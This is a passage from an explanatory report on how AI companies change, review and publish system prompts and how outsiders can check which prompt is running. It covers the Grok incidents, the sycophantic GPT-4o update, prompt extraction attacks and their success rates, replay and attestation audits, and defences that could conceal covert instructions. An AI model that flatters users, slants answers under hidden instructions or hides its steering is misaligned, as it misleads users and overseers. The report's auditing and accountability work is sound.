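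Whether these safeguards would have stopped the February edit depends on which account of it is right. If the employee acted alone, a two-person rule would have been enough, provided it covered the text that came with search results as well as the main prompt. Prompt text can be spread over several files. When xAI corrected Grok's behavior in July, Willison (2025) found the changes in two separate templates. If code reviewers saw the February line and missed the problem, another reviewer would have helped little, but a test could have caught it. Users had been asking Grok for days who spread the most misinformation, so any set of tests should have included that question.

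In July the problem lay outside the prompt file. According to xAI's full statement, reposted on the page *Groks instructies*, an update to code upstream of the bot triggered "an unintended action" that appended eleven old instructions. One was the line about not deferring blindly to mainstream authority or media, which Newsday had quoted in May from xAI's published prompt, so at least part of the revived text had once been official.

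xAI hasn't published the code, but the failure could have worked like this. A program builds the bot's instructions by joining the current prompt to several other pieces of text. One piece used to be a block of style advice. Someone later stopped the program from adding that block but left the text in the code. Months afterwards, an engineer reorganizes the program and switches the block back on by accident. The reviewer sees a change to a line or two of code, with nothing about tone or political correctness, because the old advice was already in the repository and has not changed. The prompt file has not changed either, so a rule that protects the file never applies.

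One SLSA requirement comes close to this. It counts an approval as valid for one context only, so moving reviewed text elsewhere requires a new review. That doesn't help if the text never moved. Deleting the old lines when xAI stopped using them would have helped, and NIST advises organizations to find and remove unneeded functions.

A more general remedy is to test the assembled text. Before each release, a program builds the complete instructions for a set of sample requests, just as the live service would, and compares them with stored copies. Any difference goes to a reviewer as a prompt change, whichever code caused it. In July, the reviewer would have seen eleven new lines. The method gets harder as prompts get more complicated. Ten optional blocks, each on or off, can produce 1,024 versions, and the company has to choose which ones to check.

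The July statement also describes tests that xAI runs before it changes the bot, including trials of its system prompt against the range of personas found on X. It does not say whether the update went through these tests or, if it did, how it passed. The U.S. Senate letter to Musk asked whether any evaluation before the May and July updates had shown warning signs. After the incident, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's behavior to confirm that the fix worked. Running the same simulation on 7 July with the full deployed prompt would probably have stopped the update.

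### Approved changes that went wrong

Other developers have released bad changes that passed every step of their review process. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update changed the model's weights and combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

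The automated tests generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that it felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules discourage it. The company released the model on the strength of the positive results, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

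OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The Sunday edit shows why companies want a fast route for prompt changes.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates. These are sensible changes, but user trials will remain a poor guard against covert steering because they measure what people like. An assistant that leaned towards its users' existing politics would probably do well in one.

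A year later Anthropic had a similar failure with a prompt. On 16 April 2026 it added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, because its newest model was wordy. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran ablations on the prompt, as xAI had in July 2025, with a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

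The same account covers a coding error that is closer to Grok's July failure. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and multiple kinds of tests, and the error stayed live for 15 days. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related repositories, only the newer one found the error. Anthropic is now giving its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. A reviewer would have needed the same access to notice a revived block of instructions.

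Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. It has also built tools that make the changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a waiting period and a gradual release.

A reviewer can tell little about a prompt line's effect by reading it. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, studied what developers need to find out when they change a prompt in software. They interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 make changes and surveyed 50, and from this listed 50 information needs. They then checked 72 research and commercial tools against the list. The tools left 16 of the needs unmet, including four of the most important, and developers mostly worked by hand even where tools existed.

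Liang and colleagues think some of these needs may never go away, because a model is opaque and can answer the same input differently each time. Developers therefore have to run a prompt to find out what it does. Large AI companies probably have better tools than the developers in the study, but they face the same difficulty.

A reviewer looking for covert steering would therefore easily spot a blunt instruction like February's but could easily miss a line of style advice. In July, xAI already knew which posts were hateful and which eleven lines had come back, but it still had to run experiments to work out which three of those lines were responsible.

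## How can outsiders find out which prompt is running?

A reviewer inside xAI can read the prompt file. Outsiders can see only the published prompt and Grok's answers, so they have to infer whether that prompt is the one running. They can try to get the assistant to reveal its instructions, or compare its answers with those that the published prompt produces. If the company cooperates, they can get stronger evidence, because hardware can certify which text a server loaded.

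### Getting the assistant to reveal its prompt

Prompt extraction often works because a model can repeat its instructions, and sometimes does so even when told to keep them confidential. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 studies that report success rates above 80% against commercial systems.

Confirming that the extracted text is the real prompt is harder. The model may have invented the text, as Grok may have done in May, or it may have shortened the prompt, merged lines or repeated something it found elsewhere.

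In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, then available only on xAI's $300-a-month plan, for its system prompt, and it said it could not show it. When the user asked whether the prompt forbade this, it said yes. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, first took this for a deliberate block. A screenshot from another user then suggested that the app was merely failing to display the prompt's markup. Willison later added that Heavy might be searching the web and finding the ordinary Grok 4's prompt. Outsiders had no way to tell which explanation was right, and Grok's "yes" did not settle the question because the user had suggested that answer.

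Extracting a prompt repeatedly can help show whether it is real, because an invented prompt tends to change from one chat to the next, while a real one should stay the same. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied the prompts of 88 AI products from six public collections of leaked prompts on GitHub. The people who run the collections told the researchers that they extract each prompt in several separate chats and check that the results agree.

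Lin and colleagues then compared the collections with each other. They measured overlap by doubling the number of matching characters in two versions of a prompt and dividing by the total length of both, so identical texts score 100%. Of the 88 prompts, 50 had a counterpart in another collection. The overlap was above 70% for 22 of these and at least 99% for 8.

A low overlap score doesn't mean that a text is fake. One collection's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters and another's had 237,000, because the second included the full tool definitions. Even if the longer text contained all of the shorter one, the overlap could not exceed 60%. Two versions of the GPT-5 prompt overlapped by only 26%, because the collectors had extracted them on different dates with different tools switched on. A high score can mislead too, since collectors may copy from each other or from a text the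 company published. The other 38 prompts had no second source, and Lin and colleagues say they cannot verify that any of the texts is the version now in use.

If several people extract the same line in separate sessions, it is very probably in the prompt. Failing to find a line is much weaker evidence that it is absent. Grok's February instruction to ignore certain sources seems to have arrived with the search results, so anyone who extracted the prompt in a chat without a search would have missed it. A company could also tell the model to recite the published prompt whenever someone asks, or block the real one with a filter. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) cites published defenses, including filters and prompt obfuscation. Companies adopt these defenses to protect trade secrets, but the same defenses would hide a covert instruction just as well.

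### Comparing the answers

A hidden instruction has to change some answers to serve its purpose, so an auditor can look for one with a replay test. The auditor runs the model with the published prompt, asks it and the live service the same questions, and compares the answers. The New York Times replayed old Grok prompts in a similar way. Answers vary from run to run, so the auditor needs enough of them to tell a real difference from chance.

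Suppose an auditor asks whether immigration lowers wages. With the published prompt, the model says yes in 45% of its replies. On the live service, a covert line has raised this to 60%. The standard formula for the number of replies the auditor needs from each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two identical services would look different one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of noticing a real difference, at 80%. With shares of 0.45 and 0.60, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 replies from each side.

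Smaller shifts need far more replies:

| "Yes" with the published prompt | "Yes" on the live service | Replies needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | 170 |
| 45% | 55% | 390 |
| 45% | 50% | 1,560 |
| 45% | 46% | 39,000 |

The auditor also has to guess which question to ask. Asking 20 questions makes it more likely that the right one is included, but if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, one will give a false alarm on average. Keeping the overall rate at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each question, which raises the number of replies needed per question from 170 to about 320.

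### Tests that compare whole answers

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can compare the full wording of the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test that does this to find out whether companies that rent out a model are actually running it. They asked for continuations of 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of ten replies per snippet from each source. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test adds the average similarities within the two samples, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both samples come from the same source, the result should be close to zero. The researchers treated the sources as different when the result fell in the top 5% of the values expected by chance.

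In simulations the test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as watermarking the output or storing the weights less precisely, so in a typical case it missed a real change about one time in four. Gao and colleagues then tried a stricter version on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

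Gao and colleagues were looking for changes to the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked what the same test does when only the system prompt changes. They took five small open models, kept the weights fixed and added a system message containing a single space, one short sentence, or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The test reported a difference in 10 of the 15 cases. Wang and colleagues considered these false alarms because the model was the same, but an auditor who wants to know about the prompt would count them as detections.

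The results were rather erratic, though. The test detected the single space for three of the five models but missed even the 50-token message for one. It therefore can't distinguish a trivial difference from an important one. The experiment also compared a system message with none. One covert line among several thousand words of ordinary instructions would probably affect the continuation of a Wikipedia snippet much less, so an auditor would do better to ask about contested topics.

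Chen and colleagues developed a test of whether a service is running a particular prompt, to catch people who copy other companies' prompts. The test sends at least 25 questions to both the original service and the suspect, and collects three replies to each question from each service. A separate program converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The test then checks whether the suspect's replies are closer to the original's than replies produced under an unrelated prompt from the same field. Across four model families and 288,000 responses, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the answers on average. The share was largest for math word problems, at 43%, and smallest for general exam questions, at 2%, because most of those have one right answer whatever the prompt.

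The test's score is how often it ranked a copied prompt above an unrelated one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. It scored 0.876 when both services ran the same model and 0.725 when they ran different ones. These scores are for single questions, and a majority vote over 25 questions is much more reliable.

This method, however, is a poor detector of covert steering. It still recognized prompts that another model had completely rewritten, with scores of at least 0.889. That helps someone looking for copied prompts, but a published prompt with one covert line added is also a near copy, so the test would probably report a match. A company could also cause the opposite error, making the test fail to recognize a near copy. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the score from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers, though it made almost no difference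 on the general exam questions.

### Prompt, weights or routing?

If the live answers differ from the replayed ones, the prompt may not be the reason.

The first complication is knowing which weights produced the reference answers. An auditor can be sure of this with an open model by running it on a private computer. With a closed model, the auditor usually has to put the published prompt into the company's paid interface for developers and trust that the same model runs there and in the app. Wang and colleagues say their own test cannot be used on a closed model without a reference the auditor trusts.

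That test can help tell a changed prompt from a changed model. It gives a model several tools that do the same job, such as calendar programs with different names, and records which one the model picks, a choice that depends mostly on training. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different open models that Wang and colleagues tried, but detected a difference in only one of the 15 cases where just the system message had changed. If the wording of the answers changes but the choice of tools doesn't, the cause is more likely to be the prompt than the model.

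Usage reports, which include the number of tokens the model received, can also suggest that a service adds hidden text. Wang and colleagues sent short messages to 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and nine consistently reported between 1 and 25 more tokens than the messages contained. The count doesn't show what the extra text is, and it wouldn't change if a company replaced one line with another that had the same number of tokens. Consumer apps generally don't report token counts.

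An auditor with no reference can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a low-cost test for this that needs only ordinary queries. It lists system prompt edits among the changes a service may undergo. A shift on a day with no entry in the public change log would justify a closer look, though the test cannot identify the cause.

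Many services send requests to different models depending on difficulty or load, and a company may release a new prompt to only some of its users. Both make comparisons weaker. If the covert line in the immigration example reached half of all requests, the live service would answer "yes" 52.5% of the time, and the auditor would need about 690 replies from each side instead of 170. Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect by replacing GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini for some requests. Their test detected the substitution when GPT-4o handled 40% of the requests or fewer, but not when it handled half.

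Personalization is harder to deal with, because the assistant may know a user's location, past conversations and custom settings, and an auditor's fresh account has none of these. Tests run from one country would miss an instruction that applied only to users in another. A company might also recognize an auditor's questions and answer only those honestly. Wang and colleagues consider this problem in the case of a dishonest reseller, and propose keeping some questions private and replacing them often.

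*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test to audit unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful service. A pass covers only the questions the auditor asked. When a service fails, the auditor knows that something differs but needs an extraction or the company's own records to find out what.

### Proof from the company

A company that wanted outsiders to believe its published prompt could let them check it directly. The method would combine a public log with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that not even the machine's administrators can read or alter. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the hardware side. Applied to a system prompt, it would work like this:

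1. The company publishes the prompt and enters its fingerprint, a hash like those in a chained change log, in a public append-only log.
2. When the server's program starts inside the protected environment, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the program, called a measurement. The company has published this too.
3. The program loads the prompt, computes its fingerprint and asks the hardware for a signed statement containing both fingerprints. The signature traces back to the chip maker or cloud provider, so the company can't forge it.
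4. The user's app checks the signature and looks for both fingerprints in the log. If either is missing, it doesn't send the user's message.

The signed statement, called an attestation, is stronger than a receipt that only the company signs. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts that tie an answer to the request that produced it, but notes that they don't prove there is no hidden prompt.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this general kind, which proves that a chatbot ran a particular safety filter before it replied. In tests, the check caught all 10 alterations to the filter's code, all 100 to the attestation and all 100 to the reply. But the design deliberately keeps the developer's system prompt secret by loading it after the hardware has taken the measurement, so the attestation contains no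 information about it. A company can thus use the same hardware to prove which prompt is running or to keep the prompt secret, depending on what it includes in the measurement.

Expense and delay are probably not the main obstacles. Jin and colleagues' replies took 25% to 38% longer, and their server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, though that was still only 19 cents. Much of the delay came from encryption and network traffic around a small server that called models elsewhere. The delay can be much smaller when the model itself runs in protected hardware. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports less than 1% extra delay for a large model with long inputs.

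### Apple's precedent

The best working example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple introduced it in 2024 to keep users' data private, even from its own staff. Apple lists the measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only log and publishes the software itself within 90 days. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it. The servers have no remote access for administrators and can't load new code while they run. If an Apple engineer changed a server's software without logging it, iPhones would not send requests to it.

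The 90-day limit would be too long for prompts, since an instruction that slanted answers ahead of an election could be removed before outsiders read it. Prompts are short and easy to publish, so a company could release each one when it takes effect.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run in Google's data centers, on Nvidia and Intel chips, with the full set of protections arriving over the summer. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objected that outsiders can't confirm that the servers run the source code Apple publishes, because they can't rebuild the finished software from it. The criticism is fair, but outsiders can still inspect the finished software and match it to the log. A system prompt would largely avoid the problem, because it is plain text and anyone can compute its fingerprint.

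As of December 2026, no major assistant maker appears to offer such proof for its system prompt. Apple's promises concern user data, and its description doesn't mention system prompts. It does say that the user's device assembles each request, including the prompt, so the server's attestation would not cover any instructions the device added. Meta uses similar hardware for AI features in WhatsApp, also to protect privacy, according to *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025).

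Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, may come closest to letting outsiders verify which prompt is running. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* reports that Confer's code is public and runs in a trusted execution environment, and that people with the technical skill can check what is running. If Confer keeps its system prompt in that code, they can check the prompt too. However, heise online could not determine which AI model Confer uses, according to its article *Confer*.

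ArkForge's *Your Agent's Instructions Changed. Who Approved That?* advertises a commercial service that fingerprints the complete prompt after other code has added its text and just before the request goes to the model. It is for companies that build on someone else's model and want a record for themselves. It gives those companies' users no proof, and it can't cover text that the model's maker adds afterwards.

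### What attestation would leave unproved

An attestation covers only what the company puts inside the measured program. If other software adds instructions after the program has computed the fingerprint, the proof will be valid even though the published prompt is incomplete. Grok's July failure came from code outside the prompt file, so the fingerprint would have to cover the final text, just before the model receives it. Verification would also have to account for the parts that differ between users, such as saved memories. A company can't publish those, but it could publish the template and the code that fills it in.

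*The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless. The same applies to a prompt. If xAI had logged the eleven old lines in July, they would have passed every check.

A proof about the prompt doesn't cover the weights, but a company could attest those too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside protected hardware and giving users proof that they are talking to the model that was tested. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes attested training, in which the hardware also certifies the code that records fingerprints of the training data and the finished weights. The paper notes that this shifts trust from the developer to the hardware vendor.

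Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust the vendor, but they have been very slow to produce. In 2024 Gao and colleagues cited a case in which proving a single prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, describes a system launched in 2026 that produces such proofs for Gemma 4 31B, a much larger open model from Google. Checking a proof takes less than a second. The developers call the results early and haven't said how long a proof takes to produce.

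Outsiders would also need their own tool to do the checking. On an iPhone, Apple's own software checks Apple's servers, and in a web browser the code for the check would normally come from the company that the user wants to check. Grok's public replies on X are harder to check because most people who read them never sent the request. Jin and colleagues dealt with a similar case by running their chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, where users could ask for the attestation in the chat and verify it on their own computers. xAI could similarly attach an attestation to each of Grok's posts.

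## What do companies publish, and does it match what is running?

No major assistant maker lets outsiders verify its prompt with hardware, so the public depends on what each company decides to release. As of late 2026, Anthropic was the only large developer still publishing its chat assistant's prompts as they changed. xAI's public repository is still online, but xAI appears not to have updated it since November 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't publish the prompts of their chat assistants.

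### What each company releases

| Company | What it publishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps | Tool descriptions, rules for particular features, prompts for chats with web search on, and everything for Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| xAI | Templates for Grok's apps and its bot on X, up to Grok 4.1 | Text that other code adds and, apparently, every change since November 2025 |
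| OpenAI | Instructions for Codex, its coding tool | ChatGPT's prompt |
| Google | Nothing for the Gemini chat products | Gemini's prompt |
| Meta | Nothing, as of November 2025 | Its assistant's prompt |

xAI describes its GitHub repository as prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately six chatbots answer questions about the day's news and compared the prompts that developers publish. They found separate files for Grok on X, on grok.com and in voice mode.

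Some of the conditional blocks in these files depend on whether xAI's software has classed the user's question as subjective. The published template gives Grok's instructions for subjective questions but not the criteria for deciding which questions are subjective. The question of whether immigration lowers wages, for example, could be classed either way. Suzgun and colleagues therefore treat the published text as "illustrative defaults" and not as a full specification of how Grok behaves.

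The repository still lets outsiders find instructions they would not otherwise know were in use. In July 2025, after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI deleted a line from the X bot's prompt that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Suzgun and colleagues quote the same line from the repository as it stood on 17 November 2025, so xAI had either restored it or kept it in another product's file.

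Anthropic has published prompts for its consumer apps since August 2024, and the oldest are dated July 2024. It keeps old versions online beside the new ones. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed nine prompts for six models, including four for Claude Sonnet 3.5. By late May 2026 there were 31 prompts. Willison (2026) says in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompts used to share one page and each model now has its own. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5 has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and an update of 18 January 2026.

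Anthropic also seems to publish promptly. It released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and two days later Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* compared its prompt with the previous one. One addition allowed Claude to decline when someone demands a one-word answer about a contested issue or public figure. A user who gets such a refusal can look up the rule behind it.

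Readers can also spot changes that protect the company. In September 2026 the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 gained a long section that forbids reproducing song lyrics. Willison noticed that it appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data.

Anthropic supplies the dates on its page, and nobody outside the company can confirm when a prompt went live. Willison has made it harder to rewrite the archive unnoticed by setting up a program that checks Anthropic's pages once a day and saves any changes to his own repository. He would therefore have an independent copy if Anthropic altered an old prompt.

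In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Google and Meta the same assessment: "No transparency on system prompts for frontier systems." Suzgun and colleagues found no published prompts for GPT-5 or Gemini the following spring, and neither company appears to have changed its practice since. OpenAI does publish the instructions for its coding tool, Codex, and Willison quoted from the GPT-5.5 version in April 2026. It withholds those for its chat assistant, while Anthropic publishes its chat assistant's instructions but not its coding tool's. The chat assistant matters more for covert steering because that is where people ask about politics.

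Anyone who wants to read ChatGPT's or Gemini's system prompt has to rely on collections of extracted prompts. One collection tracked by Trendshift has 17 contributors and covers both, along with Grok and Claude. Suzgun and colleagues chose not to use extracted prompts because they wanted text they could quote from the developer. They also warn that a company that publishes no prompt may still give its model the same kinds of instructions.

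### Is xAI's repository still current?

Two accounts from the spring of 2026 seem to contradict each other about which companies publish their system prompts. Willison wrote in April that Anthropic was "the only major AI lab" to publish prompts for its chat systems, although he knew about xAI's repository and had searched its history in July 2025. In May, Suzgun and colleagues named xAI as one of two developers that publish their prompts and cited an update of 17 November 2025 that added templates for Grok 4.1.

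The two accounts probably differ because xAI stopped updating the repository. At the end of May 2026, the *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, showed that the last change was six months old and rated the maintainers "Inactive". That is consistent with the November update being the last one, or close to it. So Suzgun and colleagues were right that xAI had published its prompts, and Willison, who gave no reason for his claim, was right if he meant that only Anthropic still published its prompts. SourcePulse's summary still describes the project as actively updated, but the date of the last change is better evidence.

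xAI has released several versions of Grok since then. The collection on Trendshift includes a prompt for Grok 4.2, and Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came out between July and September 2026. Templates for these versions do not appear to be in the repository. xAI probably kept editing its prompts and stopped publishing the edits. It could have used the November text unchanged for all of these versions, but that is hard to believe of a company that edited one bot's prompt three times in a week in July 2025.

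xAI's promise of May 2025 covered "every prompt change that we make to Grok", as VentureBeat reported. On the available evidence it kept this up, with gaps, for about six months. It does not seem to have announced that it was stopping.

An abandoned repository can mislead readers into taking year-old text for the current prompt. In the month of the last known update, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text, so anyone who relies on that rating now would be wrong. An auditor who ran a replay test with the published prompt would probably get different answers from those of the live service, and would learn only that the prompt is old.

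### Gaps while xAI was still publishing

The best-documented mismatch is from the July incident, because xAI itself disclosed the lines it blamed. Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and did not find it.

The gap also misled people about the cause of Grok's posts about Hitler. The repository contained one provocative line at the time, the one about politically incorrect claims, and reporters quoted it. If xAI's later tests were sound, that line was not the main cause.

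Willison concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and that the process was "clearly not adequate for the job". He inferred this from the mismatch, since xAI had not said how text gets from its servers to GitHub. He suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. This would have prevented an employee from forgetting to publish an edit, but in July it would have helped only if it had copied the assembled text and not just the prompt file.

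That same week, xAI published its prompt changes as it had promised. On 15 July the company described two faults in Grok 4 in a statement that Willison reposted. When asked for its surname, Grok had searched the web and found the meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it had searched for the views of xAI or Elon Musk so that it could match them. xAI changed the prompts, announced the change, and put the new wording on GitHub.

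In mid-July, xAI's staff deliberately edited the prompt and published the edit. A week earlier, apparently nobody at xAI had realized there was a change to publish. A repository that relies on staff to publish changes will miss accidental changes and any that someone wants to hide.

Grok 4 Heavy's failure to show its prompt is much weaker evidence of a gap, since both explanations Willison later added were innocent. The episode did draw attention to an older post by xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who had written of Grok's prompts, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason." He meant that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. The post had been deleted by July 2025, which may or may not reflect a change of policy.

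In August 2025, 404 Media reported that a fault in Grok's website was exposing the prompts behind several Grok personas, which are characters that a user can choose to talk to. One was a conspiracy theorist. The prompts show that xAI was running instructions on political subjects that it had not published, though they are a poor example of covert steering because someone who picks a conspiracy theorist expects conspiracy theories.

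Another report concerns the opposite error, in which text was published but perhaps never deployed. Anyone can propose an edit to a public GitHub repository, and the owner decides whether to merge it. xAI staff reportedly merged an outsider's political edit in May 2025, soon after the repository opened. The remaining trace is a discussion on the forum Hacker News, which the site frontpage copied. When people there remarked that the new prompts hardly mentioned South Africa, someone replied with a link to the third proposed edit. The reply suggests that an outsider had proposed adding something on the subject, but it does not show that xAI accepted the proposal, so the report remains unconfirmed.

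Even if it is true, the edit may never have reached Grok. Willison inferred that staff copy prompts from xAI's systems to GitHub, so a line added on GitHub would not reach those systems. The merge would still be embarrassing, because it would mean that xAI's reviewers had let through a political line days after the company promised stricter review. Another commenter in the same discussion guessed that xAI had cleaned up its prompts before releasing them, but offered no evidence.

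### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's published text is probably genuine but far from complete. In April 2026 Willison asked Claude for an exact copy of its tool descriptions and got entries for 23 tools, including web search, weather and past conversations. Anthropic's page has none of these descriptions. He thinks they are arguably more important than the published prompt for anyone who wants to get the most out of Claude.

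Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, measured how much published system prompts leave out. They gathered 407 system prompts from 62 companies, using four public collections. Most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, but one collection also included those Anthropic publishes, so the researchers could compare the published and leaked versions for five models.

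They then took every run of five consecutive words in each published prompt and counted how many appear word for word in the leaked text.

| Model | Published version (words) | Leaked version (words) | Share of published runs found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
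| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |

For four of the five models, most of the published text appears in the leak. The missing part may be smaller than the percentages make it look, because changing one word can break up to five runs. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, fewer than 200 scattered changes would be enough to lower the share to 76%. A different capture date or a model that paraphrased some lines could account for that many changes.

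The match supports the view that Anthropic publishes real text, with two reservations. First, collectors may have copied some passages from Anthropic's own page, which would raise the share. Second, Patsakis and colleagues flag Sonnet 4.6's 38% as an outlier, and it remains unexplained. The leaked file may be a poor capture, or Anthropic may have been running a prompt quite different from the one it published, but the study's evidence doesn't show which.

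The leaked versions are on average 6.6 times as long, and most of the extra text concerns tools. Patsakis and colleagues used a simple program to sort each passage by its main purpose. Safety made up 34.5% of the words in the published prompts but 8.9% in the leaked versions, while tools rose from 17.1% to 57.2%. In a trial on 48 passages, the program classified 35 correctly, including four of six for safety and four of six for tools. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an error. Someone who reads only the published prompts will overestimate how much of Claude's instructions is about safety.

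Most of the roughly 17,000 missing words are probably harmless, but they include instructions for the search tool, and Grok's February instruction to ignore certain sources seems to have been in that kind of text. That instruction was about ten words long. Anthropic publishes its general rules on political balance, but readers can't check whether the search instructions are consistent with them.

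Willison found a smaller gap in September 2026. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 said that Claude could end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned this, but when Willison asked the model about its tool for ending conversations, it described a detailed procedure. It would redirect the user several times, then warn that the chat might end, and then end it. According to the model, these rules come from a block that Anthropic's software adds after the core prompt when the feature is on.

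A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, as with any extracted prompt. But the procedure Claude described is specific, differs from the old published rule and fits what Anthropic has left out elsewhere. If Claude was right, Anthropic had moved the rule to an unpublished part of the prompt. Willison's repository uses an OpenAI model to summarize each change, and the model wrote that a different rule had replaced the old procedure. Someone who relied on the comparison would have concluded that Claude no longer had instructions for ending conversations. This rule is not political, but the same thing could happen to a political rule.

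### Do leaked prompts show hidden changes?

Leaked prompts seem to change much faster than published ones. Patsakis and colleagues compared each version of a prompt with the one before and counted the words added and removed, so a replaced word counts twice. Across 12 dated releases, the published Claude Sonnet prompt changed by an average of 1,319 words from one release to the next. The average was 1,424 for the published Opus prompt and 15,049 for a series of leaked Claude prompts from a comparable period.

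The researchers attribute the tenfold difference to the leak record rather than to undisclosed changes by Anthropic. Anthropic dates the published prompts and keeps their scope consistent. Volunteers captured the leaked ones, and their captures can differ in how much tool text they include, so a comparison may count thousands of words as new when Anthropic had changed nothing. In the largest step, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the leaked text gained 16,946 words and lost 9,959. About 10,000 of the added words concerned tools.

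Their caution is sensible, but the study can't show that the whole difference comes from bad captures. The published series leaves out the tool text, so any real change to that text can appear only in the leaks. If Anthropic revises its tool descriptions at the same rate as the rest of the prompt, a prompt 6.6 times as long would change by about 8,700 words per step, more than half of the leaked figure. This is a rough guess, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it rewrites the tool text. The leaks aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic makes many unpublished changes, because they mix real edits with differences in what the collectors captured.

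Patsakis and colleagues also measured leaked series for ChatGPT, at 9,632 words per step, and for Grok, at 1,940. OpenAI publishes nothing to compare with the ChatGPT figure. The Grok figure can be compared with xAI's repository, at least up to November 2025, because the repository dates every change. The four collections included a comparable official archive only for Anthropic, and no one appears to have made the Grok comparison since. It would be an easy way to check whether xAI's published prompts matched the extracted ones while xAI was still keeping the published ones up to date.

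### Why companies keep prompts secret

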